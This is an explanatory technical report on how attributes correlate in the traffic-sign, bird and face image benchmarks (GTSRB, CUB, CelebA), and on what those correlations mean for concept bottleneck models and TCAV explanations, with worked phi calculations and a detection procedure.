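# Attribute correlations in image classification benchmarks and their effect on concept-based explanations

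## Attributes, concepts and concept-based explanations

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine learning research that uses familiar visual terms, such as "round", "red border" or "yellow belly", to explain an image classifier's output. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts images into classes after training on examples whose class is known. The numbers inside it mean nothing to most people, so researchers relate them to named visual properties, which requires images labeled with those properties. In the standard image collections, many of these properties nearly always occur together.

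Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher point out in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that in the main benchmark of German traffic signs, the octagonal shape and the word "stop" appear only on stop signs. Suppose a model trained on that benchmark gives a photograph of a stop sign a score of 0.99 for "octagonal". The score is correct, but the labels for the shape and the word always occur together, so nothing in the dataset shows whether the score depends on the eight-sided outline or the four letters inside it. The difference could matter on the road, where snow can cover the letters and leave the outline visible.

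### Attributes, labels and three benchmarks

The literature uses "attribute" and "concept" loosely. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a semantic concept as a notion that people can describe in ordinary language and attach to an image as a label, and notes that other work calls this an attribute. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) also requires that a concept be shared by several images and bear directly on the prediction. In this report, an *attribute* is a visual property that a dataset records for its images or classes, and a *concept* is an attribute used as a unit of explanation. For example, "red border" is an attribute in the traffic sign data, and it becomes a concept when someone uses it to explain a prediction of "speed limit 50".

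An attribute is *shared* if it occurs in more than one class of the benchmark, like the red border, and *class-specific* if it occurs in exactly one, like the octagon. If attribute labels are assigned by class, a class-specific attribute has the same label as its class in every image. Two attributes specific to the same class then also have identical labels, so the labels cannot distinguish the octagon from any other attribute specific to stop signs.

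Most of the examples in this field come from three benchmarks. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which they built by cutting 51,840 images in 43 classes from about ten hours of daytime driving video. It came without attribute labels, so Heidemann and colleagues drew up their own list of colours, shapes, numbers and symbols (coincidentally also 43 items) and assigned them to the classes.

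*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, presents the bird benchmark CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers labelled every photograph for 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups. Most of the attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird.

CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and each photograph is labelled for 40 yes/no attributes, according to the dataset's official page, MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. This gives the "more than eight million" labels reported in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). The attributes range from demographic information to nose size, eyebrow shape and expression, according to *Leveraging Mid-Level Deep Representations For Predicting Face Attributes in the Wild* (2016).

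These datasets also differ in where their labels come from. CelebA and the original CUB use *image-level labels*, which record what is visible in each image. GTSRB uses *class-level labels*, which are assigned to a class and copied to every image in it. For example, if a branch hides the lettering on a stop sign, the photograph is still labelled as showing the word "stop".

Much of the later work on CUB uses class-level attributes instead of the original image-level ones. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied each original label, and workers differed on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) therefore took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, all of them were. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species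 after the vote, which left 112 shared attributes.

### Concept bottleneck models

In 2020, Koh and colleagues used those labels to train a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), a classifier that first predicts a set of concepts and then predicts the class from them. Researchers had applied the idea to faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those early versions. The 2020 paper gave a simple way to turn almost any modern network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept label.

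The model is a composition $f(g(x))$. The function $g$ maps an image $x$ to $k$ concept scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and $f$ predicts the class from those scores alone. For the birds, $g$ was a large image network with 112 outputs and $f$ was a single linear layer, so each species' score was a weighted sum of the concept scores.

Training involves two losses, that is, two measures of error to minimise. The concept loss $L_{C_j}$ is large when the predicted score for concept $j$ is far from its label $c_j$. The task loss $L_Y$ is large when the predicted class is far from the true class $y$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them. *Independent* training fits the two parts separately, and $f$ learns from the true concept labels:

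$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}); y^{(i)}\big)$$

*Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ actually produces, mistakes included:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big)$$

*Joint* training fits both at once, with a weight $\lambda > 0$ on the concept loss:

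$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer no longer has to match the concept labels. As $\lambda$ grows, the joint model approaches the sequential model. At intermediate values, the concept scores can shift in ways that help predict the class. Information in a score that is not in the true concept label is called *leakage*.

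The freedom improved accuracy. On CUB, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network misclassified 17.5%.

In return for the few lost points, a user can inspect the concept scores and correct them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* also tests this approach on knee x-rays, grading arthritis from ten clinical concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that score and let $f$ recompute the grade. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade from 0 to 3. However, these corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from a radiologist. On the birds they came from the class-level labels, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the results optimistic.

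Training order also affected how much correction helped. Independently trained models gained the most, as one would expect when $f$ has learned only from true labels. One joint x-ray model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when given the true values.

This kind of correction changes a number inside the model, so it shows how far the class output depends on the "octagonal" score but not what in the image that score responds to. Koh and colleagues rely on concept accuracy to link the score to the image, on the grounds that if $g$ predicts the concept correctly on held-out images, its scores presumably track the concept. They concede in a footnote that a skewed validation set can hide spurious correlations. GTSRB is skewed in this way for the stop sign, because shape and word overlap perfectly in the held-out images, as they do in the training images. A predictor of "octagonal"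 that responds only to the letters would still be accurate on the held-out images. Heidemann and colleagues found something similar on CUB, where a model's scores for the bill stayed high after they had erased the bill from the picture.

Some evidence on the other side concerns shared attributes. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50%. Their explanation is that several species share each concept, so in training the concept appears against several backgrounds and correlates less with any one of them. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to class-specific concepts like the octagon. Such a concept would have appeared against only one background in training, so the bottleneck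 models would not have had this protection.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

A CBM needs concept labels during training. For the many models already trained without them, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *concept activation vector* (CAV), a direction in a network layer that represents a concept. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) measures how sensitive a model is to that direction. Neither requires changing the model.

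The user begins by choosing a layer $l$ with $m$ units. The units' activations for an image $x$ form a vector, $a_l(x) \in \mathbb{R}^m$. The user then gathers two sets of images, one that shows the concept (photographs of striped things, say) and one that does not, usually a random selection. Together these sets make up the *probe dataset*, which can be small. In one test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

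The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface in $m$ dimensions where $v \cdot a + b = 0$. The CAV, $v_{C,l}$, is the unit vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the side with the concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Explainability* that these classifiers are usually 80 to 95% accurate.

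The direction alone does not reveal whether the model's prediction depends on it. For that, let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the output for class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at image $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(a_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_{C,l}\big) - h_{l,k}\big(a_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a_l(x)\big) \cdot v_{C,l}$$

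which is the rate at which the class output rises when the activations move a little way along the CAV. In a toy layer with two units, a gradient of $(2, -1)$ and a CAV of $(0.6, 0.8)$ give $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. The sign is positive, so a small step towards the concept raises the class output.

The *TCAV score* is the share of the images of class $k$, written $X_k$, for which the sign is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\big]$$

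Here $n_k$ is the number of images in $X_k$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the derivative is positive and 0 otherwise. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative for "striped", the score is 0.8. Only the sign of the derivative matters, so a value of 0.0004 counts as much as one of 0.4. The images in $X_k$ are an *auditing dataset*, a set used to measure a trained model's use of concepts, and they need not overlap with the probe dataset.

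Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues describe the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors. The test does remove some spurious results, such as a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer of a well-known network.

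The test detects unstable CAVs, but the CAV of a correlated attribute can be stable. If the examples of "octagonal" come from GTSRB, they are photographs of stop signs, which anyone would also use as examples of the word "stop", so 500 repetitions will give much the same vector for both. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV *entangled* when it also separates images with and without some other concept.

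### Correlated, encoded, used

Both kinds of explanation invite a quick step from "the model gives a high score for this concept" to "the model relies on this attribute". Three questions lie between the two statements:

1. Is the attribute correlated with another attribute in the data?
2. Is it encoded in the model?
3. Does the model use it for the prediction?

The correlation between two attributes is computed from the labels, without a model. The usual measure is the *phi coefficient*, the Pearson correlation of two yes/no attributes, which ranges from -1 to 1. For any pair of attributes, images with both or neither are *dependent samples*, and images with exactly one are *independent samples*. In the stop sign example, the octagon and the word "stop" have a phi coefficient of 1 and no independent samples.

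A model encodes an attribute if the attribute can be predicted from the model's activations. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to predict concepts from the activations of an ordinary bird classifier trained without concept labels. These predictions were wrong for 9% of the concept labels on average, against 3% for the bottleneck models, so the activations contained much of the concept information. They call such accuracy necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, because an attribute that can be predicted from the activations may have no effect on the output. Nicolson and colleagues likewise list whether a model represents an attribute and whether it uses that attribute as separate questions, and they built a synthetic dataset partly to answer both.

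Whether a network uses a concept is the hardest to establish, and an experiment by Kim and colleagues shows why correlation between the concept and a class is not enough. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different proportions of wrong captions. In one version every caption was right, so caption and class were perfectly correlated. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, the networks had relied more on the picture than on the caption in every version, even when every caption was right. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the proportion of wrong captions rose. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern, which supports the method, at least in a case this simple. But Kim and colleagues could check the scores only because they could leave the captions off. GTSRB doesn't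 allow the same check for octagonal shape and the word "stop", because it has no class of octagonal signs without the word.

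## How shared and class-specific attributes correlate in sign, bird and face benchmarks

The correlations among GTSRB's attributes depend partly on which attribute list is used. *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020) gives an early list, made for a network that predicts a sign's attributes alongside its class. It includes five colours for the main area and the border (white, red, blue, black and yellow), four shapes (round, triangular, square and octagonal), the ten digits, and 13 symbols, among them a truck, a bicycle and the word "stop".

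Heidemann and colleagues used a similar list. Their supplement names four main colours (white, red, blue and yellow), two border colours (white and red), the same four shapes, eight digits and 25 symbols. They left out black and the digits 4 and 9, which appear on none of the 43 signs. They added 12 symbols, mostly arrows and curves, which a bottleneck model would need. Without the arrows, the eight blue signs that tell drivers which way to go would all have the same description, round and blue, and no classifier could distinguish them from that description alone.

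Eight of the 12 new symbols are class-specific. This is hard to avoid because the attributes have to distinguish the classes, and the easiest way to do that is to give each class its own symbol.

The supplement lists the attributes but has no table showing which classes have them. Most of this table can be reconstructed from the signs themselves, but a few entries require judgement, such as whether the skidding car on the slippery road sign counts as a car. If it does, and if only the priority road and stop signs have a white border and the four signs ending a restriction have no red border, the table has 26 class-specific attributes and 17 shared ones. The shared attributes are the main colours white, red and blue, both border colours, the round and triangular shapes, the digits 0, 1, 2 and 8, the car, the truck, the diagonal stripes, and the arrows pointing right, left and straight on.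 Some entries could still be wrong, but combined with the number of training images in each class, the reconstruction reproduces the published order of the strongest pairs, the one published coefficient, and the number of pairs that could be tested.

A different attribute list would give different correlations for the same signs. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) treats "white with a red border" as a single colour, which leaves no separate white and red-border attributes to correlate. It also separates upright from inverted triangles, which makes the inverted triangle specific to the yield sign. The octagon remains a problem under any of these lists, so the paper uses artificially recombined signs.

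### The most and least correlated pairs of sign attributes

Heidemann and colleagues plot the five highest and the five lowest correlations in GTSRB. The table below lists the same ten pairs in the same order, with values calculated from the reconstructed class table and the class sizes in the training set. The training set has 39,209 images, with between 210 and 2,250 per class, according to *A lightweight network architecture for traffic sign recognition* (An, Yang and Zhang, 2024).

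| Pair of attributes | Where they occur | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| octagonal, "stop" | both only on the stop sign | 1.00 |
| yellow, square | both only on the priority road sign | 1.00 |
| white main colour, red border | every sign with a red border is white inside | 0.93 |
| yellow, white border | every yellow sign has a white border, and so does the stop sign | 0.84 |
| square, white border | the same two signs | 0.84 |
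| white border, red border | never on the same sign | -0.46 |
| white main colour, white border | never on the same sign | -0.49 |
| blue main colour, red border | never on the same sign | -0.67 |
| white main colour, blue main colour | never on the same sign | -0.72 |
| round, triangular | never on the same sign | -0.84 |

The priority road sign is a yellow square with a white border. Yellow and square correlate perfectly, but the white border can't be specific to this sign, because the published ranking puts its correlation with yellow below the correlation between white and red border, which is itself less than 1. The German stop sign also has a white edge, which would explain the lower value.

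Most of the other pairs follow from how Germany designs its signs. Stallkamp and colleagues note that road signs follow clear principles of colour, shape, icons and text, and that signs with the same general meaning look alike. *Traffic Sign Detection Based on SSD Combined with Receptive Field Module*, which uses a companion benchmark of German street scenes, sorts the signs into three main groups: round blue signs for instructions, white triangles with a red border for dangers, and white circles with a red border for prohibitions. A red border therefore nearly always comes with a white interior and never with a blue one. Of the 16 possible pairings of four main colours and four shapes, only six occur in GTSRB: white with round or triangular, red with round or octagonal, blue with round, and yellow with square.

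This redundancy helps drivers, who can tell from a sign's outline and colour whether it is a warning before they are close enough to read it. But it also means that sign benchmarks lack the images that would show which property a model has learned.

### What phi measures when classes determine the attributes

Let $p$ be the share of images with attribute $A$, $q$ the share with attribute $B$, and $r$ the share with both. Then

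$$\phi = \frac{r - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

The numerator measures how far the actual overlap $r$ is from $pq$, the overlap that two unrelated attributes would have. With class-level labels, a class-specific attribute can relate to any other attribute in only a few ways, each with a simple formula.

If $A$ and $B$ are both specific to the same class, they occur in exactly the same images, so $r = p = q$ and

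$$\phi = \frac{p - p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1$$

The octagon and the word "stop" have a phi of 1 whatever the size of the class. Stop signs are only 780 of the 39,209 training images, or 2%, but phi would still be 1 if they were half of the dataset.

Now suppose that $A$ is specific to one class and $B$ is a shared attribute that this class also has. Every image with $A$ then has $B$, but not the other way round. The overlap is $r = p$, and

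$$\phi = \frac{p(1-q)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

For $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.5$ this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.14$$

Two attributes can have a weak correlation even when one never occurs without the other. GTSRB has many such pairs. For example, every image in the benchmark that shows the wild animals symbol also shows a red border, but the two attributes have a phi of only 0.09 because the symbol appears in 2% of the training images and the red border in about 73%.

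Phi here also depends on how many photographs each class has. Yellow and octagonal are each specific to one of the two signs with a white border, so both have the same logical relation to the white border. However, the training set has 2,100 priority road signs and only 780 stop signs, so phi is 0.84 for yellow and 0.51 for octagonal. If all 43 classes were the same size, both would be 0.70. Kronenberger and Haselhoff evened out the classes by adding altered copies of images, which alone would have changed many of these correlations without creating any new combination of attributes.

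If the class lacks $B$, the two attributes never meet. Then $r = 0$ and

$$\phi = -\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.5$ this comes to -0.14. Two attributes specific to different classes, each making up 2% of the data, have a correlation of only -0.02. The word "stop" and the animal symbol have this correlation, although they never appear on the same sign. Someone scanning a correlation matrix for strong colours would pass over the pair as if they were unrelated.

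Round and triangular also never occur together, and their phi is -0.84 because both are common. Phi would reach -1 only if every sign had exactly one of the two shapes, but the stop and priority road signs have neither.

### A worked example with the digits 1 and 2

Shared attributes can overlap partially, and the digits 1 and 2 are a good example because Heidemann and colleagues print their coefficient, 0.64. The digit 1 is on the speed limit signs for 100 and 120, and the digit 2 is on those for 20 and 120. The training set has 1,440 images of the 100 sign, 1,410 of the 120 sign and 210 of the 20 sign, which fill the four combinations as follows:

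| | with "2" | without "2" | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| with "1" | 1,410 | 1,440 | 2,850 |
| without "1" | 210 | 36,149 | 36,359 |
| total | 1,620 | 37,589 | 39,209 |

In terms of counts instead of shares, phi is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two others, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

$$\phi = \frac{1410 \times 36149 - 1440 \times 210}{\sqrt{2850 \times 36359 \times 1620 \times 37589}} \approx \frac{50.67 \text{ million}}{79.44 \text{ million}} \approx 0.64$$

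This agrees with the published value. It also gives 1,650 independent samples (images with exactly one of the two digits), but only 210 of these, the images of the 20 sign, show a 2 without a 1.

According to Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset*, the benchmark's official page, the training images come in tracks of 30, each showing one physical sign. The 210 training images for the 20 km/h limit therefore show only seven signs, photographed repeatedly as the car approached. Stallkamp and colleagues dropped every class with fewer than nine physical signs and put a quarter of the images in the test set, always keeping the images of one sign together. That leaves only two or three more signs for this limit in the test set. These signs are a small basis for deciding whether a model can recognise the digit 2 on its own.

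Without the 210 images of the 20 sign, the digit 2 would be specific to the 120 sign and would always appear with a 1. Phi would rise only from 0.64 to 0.69, because those images are a small part of the total. They still matter a great deal for testing the model, because they are the only images that show a 2 without a 1.

### Why only 18 of 903 pairs have all four combinations

To test whether a model confuses two attributes, Heidemann and colleagues needed images of all four combinations: both attributes, only the first, only the second, and neither. The 43 attributes make $43 \times 42 / 2 = 903$ pairs, but the team found all four combinations for only 18.

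Class-specific attributes account for most of the failures. Suppose that $A$ occurs in only one class. Class-level labels give every image of that class the same value for any other attribute $B$, so either no image has $A$ with $B$ or no image has $A$ without $B$. This rules out all 767 pairs that contain at least one of the 26 class-specific attributes.

The 17 shared attributes form the other 136 pairs, and 118 of these fail as well. In some, one attribute implies the other. For example, the digit 1 occurs only on the 100 and 120 signs, so it never appears without a 0. In others, the two attributes exclude each other, like white and blue as main colours. The remaining 18 pairs include white and round, red border and digit 0, car and truck, and right arrow and straight-on arrow. Phi is between -0.2 and 0.2 for twelve of them, between 0.2 and 0.6 for four, and above 0.6 for two.

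Of the 18 pairs with all four combinations, the digits 1 and 2 have the highest phi, at 0.64. Every GTSRB pair that correlates more strongly therefore lacks at least one combination. A model is most likely to confuse the attributes in these pairs, but none of the pairs can be compared on all four combinations.

More photographs of the same 43 classes would not supply the missing attribute combinations, because the classes determine which combinations occur. A thousand more stop signs would all have both the octagon and the word "stop", and a thousand more speed limit signs would have neither. Labelling attributes per image would help slightly, since a stop sign with snow over the letters would then count as an octagon without a visible word. But such images are rare, and a model might recognise them by the snow.

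Adding a class can supply a missing combination of attributes if a suitable sign exists. Yellow and square always occur together in GTSRB, but German roads also have blue square signs, such as the one for parking. Stallkamp and colleagues originally recorded 70 classes and kept 43, so the link between yellow and square may be partly due to the exclusion of rare signs. Kronenberger and Haselhoff noticed this link and added artificial square signs in other colours. Adding a real class would not work for the octagon, because Germany has only one octagonal sign.

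Collections from several countries offer more variety. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) describes the signs in the Mapillary benchmark by shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text, and finds 244 combinations. An international collection can include octagons without the English word "stop", because stop signs in Quebec often have the word "arrêt" and those in much of Latin America have "pare" or "alto". Octagons with a different meaning are harder to find, since most countries reserve the shape for stop signs.

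### Neighbouring and overlapping parts in the bird benchmark

CUB has far fewer empty combinations than the traffic signs. Its 112 attributes make 6,216 pairs, and the corresponding chart by Heidemann and colleagues covers 5,095 of them (82%), compared with 2% for the signs. This is presumably because the ten-species minimum set by Koh and colleagues left no class-specific attributes, and because 200 species allow more varied combinations than 43 signs do.

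Most of the correlations are also modest. Of the 5,095 pairs, 4,011 have a phi between -0.2 and 0.2, 696 are between 0.2 and 0.6, and 119 are above 0.6. Those 119 pairs are a small proportion of the total, but the GTSRB chart has only two strongly correlated pairs.

The highest correlation is between a blue forehead and a blue crown. The next four are all between yellow attributes: underparts and belly, underparts and primary colour, breast and belly, and belly and primary colour. Heidemann and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that parts close together tend to have the same colour. Their full matrix shows the same pattern for other parts, such as the upperparts and the wings.

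Position seems to explain the correlation between the forehead and crown, which are adjacent patches of feathers, but it only partly explains the yellow pairs. A bird's underparts include its breast and belly, so a bird with a yellow belly has at least partly yellow underparts by definition. The primary colour is a judgement about the whole bird, and a large yellow belly naturally influences it. These attributes correlate partly because the form has separate questions about the same feathers.

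A correlation coefficient doesn't show whether a model is making a mistake when it infers one attribute from another. A model that infers yellow underparts from a yellow belly is using the right feathers, because the belly is part of the underparts. But a model that infers a blue forehead from a blue crown is relying on a different part of the bird, and would fail on a bird with only one of the two.

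At the other end of the ranking, two of the bottom five pairs combine attributes that contradict each other by definition. A bill can't be both shorter than the head and about as long as it, and a small bird of 5 to 9 inches can't also be a medium one of 9 to 16. The other three pairs reflect biology. Medium-sized birds tend not to have short bills or a perching bird's shape, and birds with that shape tend not to have bills as long as their heads. The definitions don't require these correlations, and a benchmark with different species could have weaker ones.

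### Social patterns and expressions in the face benchmark

The correlations in CelebA come largely from how people present themselves. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) computed the correlations among its 40 attributes and found two distinct blocks, one associated with men and the other with women. For example, beards and neckties often occur together in pictures of men, while moustaches and makeup rarely appear on the same face.

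A beard doesn't cause anyone to wear a necktie, and the two need not be related among men at all. Take an invented collection in which half of the people are men, 30% of the men have a beard, 20% wear a necktie, and the two are unrelated. No woman has either. Among the men phi is then 0. In the whole collection, beards have a share of 0.15, neckties 0.10, and both together 0.03, so

$$\phi = \frac{0.03 - 0.15 \times 0.10}{\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.14$$

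The correlation comes entirely from mixing the two sexes. Many of the 40 attributes are more common in one sex, so the same mixing can correlate dozens of pairs at once. This is why the correlated attributes form blocks rather than isolated pairs.

Erogullari and colleagues also mention that high cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth often occur together in CelebA. A smile raises the cheeks and often parts the lips, so one facial movement can produce all three labels. This correlation is physical rather than social, so it is closer to the one between belly and underparts in birds than to the one between beard and necktie.

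CelebA labels each image separately, so two photographs of the same person can have different labels for smiling or for a necktie. Dataset builders could therefore make rare combinations more common without generating artificial faces. They could look for more photographs of women in neckties or men with makeup, or select from the existing photographs so that rarer combinations make up a larger share. Selecting would discard some images, and balancing one pair of attributes could unbalance another.

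## Detecting attribute correlations in a dataset

The correlations among signs, birds and faces are easy to explain once someone has found them. Finding them in a new dataset takes only the labels, so researchers can do it before they explain a model. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of attributes, count the images in all four combinations of yes and no, and note any combination that is empty or nearly empty.
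2. Compute phi and both conditional probabilities, that is, the share of images with A that also have B, and the share of images with B that also have A. Compare each with the base rate, the attribute's share of all images.
3. If a pair stands out, repeat the count within the groups of a third attribute, such as sex in the face data.
4. Predict each attribute from all the others, to catch relations that no single pair shows.

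Deciding which attribute pairs are "nearly empty" requires a cutoff. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), which studies how models exaggerate associations in their training data, compares black, blond and brown hair in CelebA and keeps only the 23 attributes that occur more than 500 times with each colour. A cutoff based on the number of images can still mislead, because several images may show the same object. In GTSRB, the 210 training images of the 20 km/h sign show only seven physical signs. A cutoff also removes the pairs that most need attention, so it makes sense to keep a list of the removed pairs.

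### Blond hair and neckties

The 500-image rule removes the necktie attribute, among others. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026), a paper on computing TCAV scores faster, gives blond hair and neckties as an example of a known confounder in CelebA, where about 99.35% of the people with blond hair wear no necktie. The paper suggests that a network trained to recognise hair colour might therefore learn the necktie as a shortcut.

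The percentage sounds like a near-perfect rule, but few people in CelebA wear a necktie at all. Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues image datasets, counts 29,983 images with blond hair and 14,732 with a necktie, out of about 202,600. If 0.65% of the blond images show a necktie, that is about 195 images, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | necktie | no necktie | total |
|---|---|---|---|
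| blond | 195 | 29,788 | 29,983 |
| not blond | 14,537 | 158,079 | 172,616 |
| total | 14,732 | 187,867 | 202,599 |

The base rate for "no necktie" is 187,867 out of 202,599, or 92.7%. Among people who are not blond it is 91.6%. So the 99.35% is less than seven points above what a random sample of the dataset would give. With the same formula as for the digits 1 and 2 on the traffic signs,

$$\phi = \frac{195 \times 158079 - 29788 \times 14537}{\sqrt{29983 \times 172616 \times 14732 \times 187867}} \approx \frac{-402 \text{ million}}{3785 \text{ million}} \approx -0.11$$

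The correlation between neckties and hair colour is weak. "Not blond" is the better guess whether or not a person wears a necktie, since 84% of people without one and 99% of people with one are not blond. Knowing about the necktie therefore doesn't improve the guess.

A significance test would not have shown that the correlation is weak. The usual chi-squared statistic for a two-by-two table is $N\phi^2$, which is about 2,290 here, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 200,000 images, almost every pair of attributes exceeds that threshold.

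But phi also understates how rarely the two attributes occur together. Blond hair and neckties are so rare in CelebA that phi could not have fallen below -0.12 even if no blond person wore a necktie, so -0.11 is close to the limit. Only 0.65% of blond people wear neckties, against 8.4% of everyone else. If the two attributes were unrelated, about 2,180 images would show both, but only 195 do. The correlation is weak for predicting one attribute from the other, but it leaves very few images with both attributes for testing whether a model confuses them.

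Aslam and colleagues found TCAV scores near 1 for "necktie" on the class "not blond" in most of the layers they tested. These scores could reflect the necktie itself or something else about the people who wear one.

### What each measure catches and misses

Different measures give very different numbers for the same pair of attributes. The table includes mutual information and Jaccard similarity, which *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* (Amjad, Seitz and colleagues, 2026) used on labels for photographs of everyday scenes. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one attribute reveals about the other. Jaccard similarity is the number of images with both attributes divided by the number with at least one.

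| Measure | Blond and necktie | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts | 195 images with both | combinations too rare to test | whether the count is surprising |
| Conditional probability | 99.35% of blond people have no necktie | one attribute implying another | the base rate |
| Phi | -0.11 | association in either direction, on one scale for all pairs | strict rules about rare attributes |
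| Mutual information | 0.012 bits | any dependence between the two | its sign, and strict rules about rare attributes |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.004 | overlap between rare attributes | attributes that avoid each other |

Conditional probabilities need to be computed in both directions because they can differ greatly. Amjad and colleagues report that 91% of the scene photographs with a backpack also show a person, but only 8% of those with a person also show a backpack. A model that inferred a person from a backpack would usually be right, but the reverse inference would usually be wrong.

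None of these measures gives the cause of a correlation. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) counts 166 blond people in CelebA who are bald or wear a hat. That is 0.55% of blond people, while 8.2% of everyone else is bald or wears a hat, and phi is again -0.11. Much of this correlation arises because a hat covers the hair and a bald head has little hair to label, whereas a necktie does not hide the wearer's hair colour.

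Sex probably explains the neckties. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that women make up 94% of the images with blond hair. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, report a correlation of 0.33 between "necktie" and the dataset's label "male". Given the base rates of these two labels, this moderate-looking correlation means that about 99.8% of the people with neckties are labeled "male".

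Step 3 of the procedure tests whether sex explains the correlation between blond hair and neckties. CelebA has 84,434 images labelled male, of which about 17% show a necktie. About 1,800 of these male images show blond hair. If nearly all of the 195 blond people with neckties are men, then 11% of blond men wear one, and phi among men is about -0.03. Among women, phi must be close to zero because only a few dozen wear a necktie. Sex therefore accounts for most, but not quite all, of the original phi of -0.11.

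Wrong labels can distort all of these figures, especially in the small cells. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), researchers relabelled samples of CelebA images by hand and judged 30% of the positive necktie labels wrong, compared with 1% of the negative ones. They suspect that the original labellers saw whole photographs, while most users of the dataset work with versions cropped to the face.

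The 1% matters more here than the 30%. If it held for the 29,788 blond images without a necktie label, nearly 290 of them would contain neckties, more than the 195 already in the table. The true number is probably lower, because most of the missed neckties are presumably on men. The 1% is also uncertain, since it is based on nine images out of 928. Still, looking through 195 photographs takes less than an hour and is worthwhile for anyone who plans to rely on such a cell.

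### When several attributes together determine another

All of the measures so far compare two attributes at a time, and two-way comparisons can look perfect while a third attribute carries no information of its own. Take an invented benchmark with four signs and equally many photographs of each:

| Sign | round | red border | arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
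| 4 | yes | yes | no |

The phi coefficient can be 0 for every pair of attributes even when two attributes together determine a third. This happens in a dataset of signs where an arrow appears exactly when the sign is round or has a red border, but not both, and each pair of these attributes occurs in all four combinations equally often. A network could then predict "arrow" perfectly from the shape and border, without using the arrow itself.

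Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical as the combinations get larger. CelebA's 40 attributes form 780 pairs, 9,880 triples, and $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible descriptions of a face. A shortcut is to predict each attribute from all the others. Park and He did this for one CelebA label, "attractive", using a large set of small decision trees that can pick up combinations of attributes. Repeating this for the other 39 attributes would complete the check.

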